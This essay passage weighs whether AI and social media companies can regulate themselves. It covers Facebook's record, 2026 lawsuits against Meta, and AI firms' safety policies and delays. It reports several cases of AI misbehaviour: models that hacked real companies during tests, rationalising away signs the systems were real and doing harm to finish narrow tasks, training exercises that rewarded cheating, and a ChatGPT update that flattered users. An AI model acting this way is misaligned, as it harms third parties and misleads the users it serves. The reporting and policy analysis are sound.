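The evidence about conduct is less ambiguous. The journalist Karen Hao (2021) reported in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* that, according to a 2016 internal presentation, Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. The following year, a Facebook task force began studying whether maximising engagement (how much people click, comment and share) contributed to polarisation. It found a correlation and proposed fixes, such as suggesting a wider range of groups, but admitted that some of its ideas were "antigrowth". Most of the proposals were not adopted, and the task force disbanded.

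Hao reports that Facebook engineers tested each new ranking model on a small group of users and discarded it if engagement fell too much. This process could favour posts that made people angry without anyone intending it. It is a good example of Marcus's externality, since Facebook counted the clicks but not most of the harm.

Facebook also had a Responsible AI team, which started in 2018 with five people under another name. The team discussed ways to reduce polarization, but former employees told Hao that work that did not help growth struggled to get support. After Republicans accused Facebook of bias against conservatives, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg met the team's leader, and bias in algorithms became the team's priority. Facebook denied that it had chosen the topic to protect growth and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". Many of Hao's sources were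 anonymous, and Facebook could not find a record of a proposal they described to show vulnerable users fewer depressing posts.

Later that year Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of internal documents. One reported that 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Newspapers sometimes presented this as a third of all teenage girls. Facebook correctly replied that the figure covered only girls who already had the problem. It added that on most other issues, more of the affected teenagers said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The survey recorded only what teenagers believed, so it couldn't prove that Instagram harmed them, but it gave the company a reason to investigate further and to tell the public what it had found.

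### Myanmar and LeCun's reply

LeCun told Hao that her article was full of "factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent", but her case does not depend on ill intent. Many of his tweets were about whether Facebook causes polarization, and the research gives him some support there. The tweets do not explain why managers dropped the fixes their own staff had proposed.

LeCun's defence was weakest on Myanmar, where the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya Muslims out of the country from August 2017. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence there. LeCun said Facebook had acted quickly once it saw what was happening, though "certainly not quickly enough to prevent some bad things from happening". Facebook took down the government's fake accounts, hired Burmese-speaking moderators and built translation and hate-speech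 systems for Burmese.

The timing counts against LeCun, because activists had warned Facebook for years before the Rohingya were expelled from Myanmar. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. The company could have hired more moderators without any breakthrough in AI. It did not remove the army chief's account until August 2018, a year after the expulsions began. Myanmar is probably Marcus's strongest example, because the harm was enormous and Facebook admitted part of the failure, although nobody can say how many attacks would have happened without Facebook.

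LeCun's point about AI and hate speech is partly right. By early 2021 Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found about 97% before any user complained. Yet the documents Haugen disclosed include an internal estimate that Facebook acted on only 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the site. These figures can both be true. If users write 10,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 400, including 388 found by software, then software found 97% of the removed posts but under 4% of all the hateful posts. Facebook answered that the measure that matters is how often people see hate speech, which it put at about five views in every 10,000.

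The detection systems were an engineering achievement. But Hao reported that while one set of models looked for posts to remove or demote, another kept promoting whatever got the most engagement. Facebook's engineers could reduce the harm from hateful posts more effectively than its critics sometimes admit, but they did not control what the company used the rest of the system for.

### Checking the companies from outside

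Self-regulation would be easier to trust if outsiders could check it. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers, including Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers. The company said it was protecting privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official replied that the order did not require it to disable the accounts. In 2023 X ended free access to its data for most researchers. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track popular posts, and offered a replacement with more restricted access.

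The 2020 election studies depended on Meta's cooperation too. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research sound but described its independence as "by permission".

Twitter was more open for a while. Rumman Chowdhury, who had criticized Facebook's narrow focus in Hao's article, led its machine-learning ethics team. In 2021 Luca Belli, a member of the team, and colleagues published an unflattering study of Twitter's own algorithm. They used a control group of nearly two million accounts without the algorithmic feed and found that the algorithm amplified mainstream right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries. Twitter's self-regulation had produced useful research, but it depended on the owner's support, and Elon Musk laid off almost the entire team within days of buying the company in October 2022.

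### In court

Lawsuits have since revealed some of what outsiders could not study. Witnesses described an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scroll were "addictive-like", according to the New Mexico judgment. According to a 2019 document on inappropriate contact with children, 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In a 2022 presentation, staff reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users behaved in ways associated with problematic use. McCoy, one of the researchers whose accounts Facebook had disabled, was an expert witness.

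In the first of two stages in New Mexico's case, a jury found in March 2026 that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. It set a penalty of $5,000 for each violation, $375 million in total. The judge had told jurors to count under-18s who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The verdict is therefore about deception, and jurors did not have to decide how much mental illness Instagram causes.

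The judge then ruled in August that Meta had created a public nuisance. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, hoping to limit the court's order, since a judge may stop the pollution without closing the factory. The judge accepted the comparison and treated harm to children as the pollution. Marcus had used almost the same image to explain an externality. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and adopt safety measures for teenagers over five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*). Source NM reported that $420 million of this is for treating the harm and that Meta said it would appeal.

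In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she became hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

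The largest child-safety case ended in a settlement. California and other states had accused Meta of designing addictive features and hiding the risks, which Meta denied. Ruwitch (2026), in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, reported testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, that internal studies found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta publicly acknowledged. The states also accused the head of Instagram of promoting a "Take a Break" feature that few teenagers used.

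Meta settled in the trial's second week, and a federal judge approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta must set a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s, block their overnight use unless a parent objects, hide their "like" counts and accept an independent auditor. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the deal also sets up a research foundation, which will receive data from users who consent. A settlement is not a finding of fact. The cost is also modest for Meta, since even the full $17 billion, spread over ten years, is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year.

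Two conditions in Meta's settlement with states support Marcus's argument about competition, because a company that limits teenagers' use on its own may lose them to a rival. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reported that Meta will pay about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay a matching amount. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that the daily limit will fall to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms.

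More cases are under way. In September a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about matters including privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. A judge then ordered the company to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. In late October Meta and Snap faced another jury over alleged harm to teenagers, according to Euronews' *Meta and Snap in court again over social media's harms* (2026).

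### How much of Marcus's premise holds

The evidence supports a narrow version of the premise. Meta found signs that its products were harming people, dropped or delayed some remedies that would have reduced engagement, and told the public less than it knew. The emergency measures of 2020 show that Facebook could cut misinformation substantially when it chose to. The evidence does not support the broader claim that social media broke democracy and caused most of the rise in teenage depression.

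This record may be unfair to Meta in some ways. Leakers and plaintiffs' lawyers choose the worst documents, and a company that never studied its users would have had nothing to leak. Much less is known about TikTok. The New Mexico judge also found that Meta's platforms have benefits and that other companies share the blame. Some of the shelved fixes might have made Facebook worse for users as well as less profitable. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) accuses Meta of putting growth ahead of safety but warns people who celebrate the verdicts to consider what they are cheering for.

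Still, a company can fail to police itself even if the worst harm people blame on it had other causes. Suppose a factory's chemists suspect that its waste is poisonous, its managers reject a filter as too expensive, and its spokesmen tell the neighbours that the water is fine. Even if doctors later trace the neighbours' illness to something else, the neighbours would be foolish to rely on the factory's next assurance.

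Marcus needs only the narrow version for his argument about companies, because accepting "we won't deploy them" means trusting a company to respond well to bad news about its own product. His argument about governments depends more on the size of the harm, since early regulation has drawbacks too. The dates give that argument some support. Meta had an internal report on addictive features by 2018, the states sued in 2023, and the judgments came in 2026, with appeals still pending.

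## What AI companies have done when setting their own safety rules

AI companies now have their own record, so the argument no longer has to rest on social media. If LeCun is right, a company that finds its system unsafe will fix it or hold it back, even when it loses a lot by doing so. If Marcus is right, companies will do this when they have little to lose or someone forces them to, but will usually put competing first when safety would set them back a lot.

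Marcus and LeCun would both expect a company to withdraw an embarrassing product that earns nothing. Both would also expect it to fix problems after a lawsuit, since LeCun counted on pressure from customers and regulators. The most useful cases for comparing their views are therefore those in which a company gave up something valuable without being forced to, or continued after a warning.

### Galactica and ChatGPT

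Meta withdrew Galactica in November 2022 after only three days online, and no law played a part in the decision. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces the parting message, in which the developers thanked users for their feedback and offered the models to interested researchers. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the code, so Meta had mainly withdrawn a website rather than the model.

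Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented references, and kept it online. A critic named Shah had more or less predicted this in an article on Galactica that Hasnain (2022) reposted. Shah said big technology companies would keep releasing such systems because they feel they must, "otherwise someone else might". The contrast with Galactica fits Marcus's argument. But ChatGPT was far more useful than Galactica, so OpenAI had better reasons than fear of rivals to keep it running.

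### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closest to putting LeCun's assurance in writing. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

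Anthropic (2026) said the policy had pushed it to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated them in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier safety promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

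Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It said that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. This may well be correct, and it is very close to Marcus's point about Altman and Microsoft that one company's good intentions do not restrain its rivals. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of competitive pressure.

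Another of Anthropic's reasons was that it had difficulty testing how dangerous its models were. This is a problem for LeCun, whose promise assumes that engineers will recognise an unsafe system. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.

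Anthropic announced the change itself, and no law prohibited it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. LeCun could fairly reply that Anthropic did not release a system it knew to be unsafe. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can drop when keeping it looks expensive.

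### The delays of autumn 2026

Nine months later, the same company provided the best evidence for LeCun's view. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) because its filters against misuse were not good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also quotes him as saying that the company had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Anthropic held back products it could have sold because it judged its safeguards inadequate, as LeCun said companies would.

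Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, roughly how well the model does what its makers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

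The sacrifice may be smaller than that suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this estimate slightly too low. He was more impressed by Anthropic's trial 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones, although it sounds like a smaller measure. He estimated that keeping up this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Investors do not seem to have minded the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market next opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, though the rise may have had other causes.

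A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. Its staffing decisions are better evidence of sincerity. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access similar to its employees', which should help them check its account.

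No law required Anthropic to do any of this, and no outsider can hold the company to its delay. But Anthropic was under pressure. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition publicly declared that it was not a safe AI lab, and on the day trading began, protesters gathered outside its headquarters.

### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026 several companies admitted that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests. In OpenAI's case the target was Hugging Face, and LeCun blamed the attack on leaky sandboxes. Altman said the attack forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

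OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own testing of a Claude model. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, and blamed an error by a testing partner, according to CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

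Anthropic also traced its July cases to a partner's mistake, but it accepted that its models were partly at fault. In its preliminary view, the models had explained away signs that the systems were real, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks and added monitoring that can stop a test. It later signed an agreement that lets staff share confidential information with investigators from METR, an independent evaluator.

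This is fairly close to LeCun's picture of engineers finding faults and fixing them. But according to Anthropic's post, by spring 2026 the company was creating training exercises for its models faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises for problems, including some that rewarded cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic did slow its work to make repairs, but it suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents.

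### Chatbots already on sale

Some of the most serious harms attributed to chatbots involve children. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued that October, and the company announced new protections for teenagers the same day. In November 2025, with more lawsuits pending, the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with the boy's mother and other families. The settlement did not determine whether the chatbot caused his death.

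In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility but acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It introduced parental controls in September.

Meta's case most resembles that of the Facebook documents. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though no technical difficulty had stopped Meta from forbidding them. Meta confirmed that the document was real, said those passages were errors and removed them after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

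A company can override a warning without bad intent, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that it praised users' foolish ideas, then withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it went ahead because its measurements looked good and users in a trial liked the update. LeCun could cite the quick withdrawal in support of his view, while Marcus could cite the reason for the release, which resembles Facebook's habit of judging new ranking models by engagement.

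### Meta and the European code

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta's refusal to sign the code is weaker evidence for Marcus than it first appears. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, which binds Meta whether it signs or not, and a company can object to the code without releasing anything unsafe. The refusal is also consistent with the principles of LeCun, who was still Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. He opposes thresholds based on computing power, and the code's safety chapter applies mainly to models trained with more than a set amount of it. Still, Meta declined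 outside scrutiny that most of its main rivals accepted.

| Case | Who brought the problem to light? | What led to the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 2022 | Scientists who tried it | Public criticism |
| Flattering ChatGPT, 2025 | Testers beforehand, then users | OpenAI's own decision, after complaints |
| Meta and the EU code, 2025 | Meta announced its refusal | No change; the Act still applies |
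| Chatbots and minors, 2024–2026 | Families and reporters | Lawsuits, news reports and political pressure |
| Anthropic's dropped promise, 2026 | Anthropic | Expected competition and doubts about its tests |
| Break-ins during tests, 2026 | Mostly the companies; in one case a government body | The companies' own decisions, after the incidents |
| Anthropic's delays, 2026 | Anthropic | Its own decision, under public pressure |

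Companies did best on dangers that could become catastrophes or had already embarrassed the industry, and worst on harm to individual customers, where outsiders usually had to force them to act. This supports Marcus on the products he was mostly discussing. It also gives LeCun some support on the larger dangers he was discussing, although none of the companies' systems is the superhuman machine he promised to withhold.

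### Rules that already apply

Some binding rules now exist, so the companies' record does not show how they would behave under self-regulation alone. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission can impose fines from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying another part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring software.

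US states have led on AI regulation, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Washington is debating whether to override them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the state can enforce a promise only while the company keeps it in its framework. Another California law requires companion chatbots to follow a protocol for users who mention suicide, and lets injured people sue. New York has passed its own frontier-model law, the RAISE Act.

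Companies' good behaviour since 2025 may therefore be partly due to the law, though Anthropic says the companies' voluntary policies helped to shape the laws. The public record is also incomplete, because it leaves out any dangerous project that a company quietly cancelled and any failure that it hid.

Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors would provide some of the independent checking that social media lacked. But the companies will choose and pay them, and because the accord is voluntary, it gives nobody the power to stop a release if an audit finds serious problems.

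### Asking for regulation

Many people inside the industry now agree with Marcus that companies cannot restrain themselves alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of frontier AI companies published in July, now has 1,386 signatories. It describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down unilaterally and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, and asked governments to make other companies admit evaluators as Anthropic was doing. By November he wanted laws that would require risk assessments and independent testing and let the government block dangerous training and releases.

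Amodei still believes in what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Competition can improve safety this way, but only through practices that recruits, customers or journalists can see and care about.

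Social media executives also asked for rules. Mark Zuckerberg told CNN in March 2018 that he wasn't sure Facebook shouldn't be regulated. In March 2019 he called in The Washington Post for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. Facebook published a paper on how governments might regulate content in February 2020. In March 2021 Zuckerberg proposed to Congress that large platforms should keep their legal immunity only if they had systems for removing unlawful material, which Facebook already had. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the plan would entrench Facebook against smaller competitors.

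LeCun makes this regulatory-capture objection about AI, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of it. An analysis from Fudan University describes the company's safety advocacy as part of a strategy that strengthens its market position. But some of Amodei's requests would be odd for a company seeking only protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the rules should not shield AI companies from lawsuits.

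Asking for regulation also places little burden on a company until lawmakers act, and executives can change their minds. In May 2023 Altman suggested to senators that an agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing AI would be disastrous.
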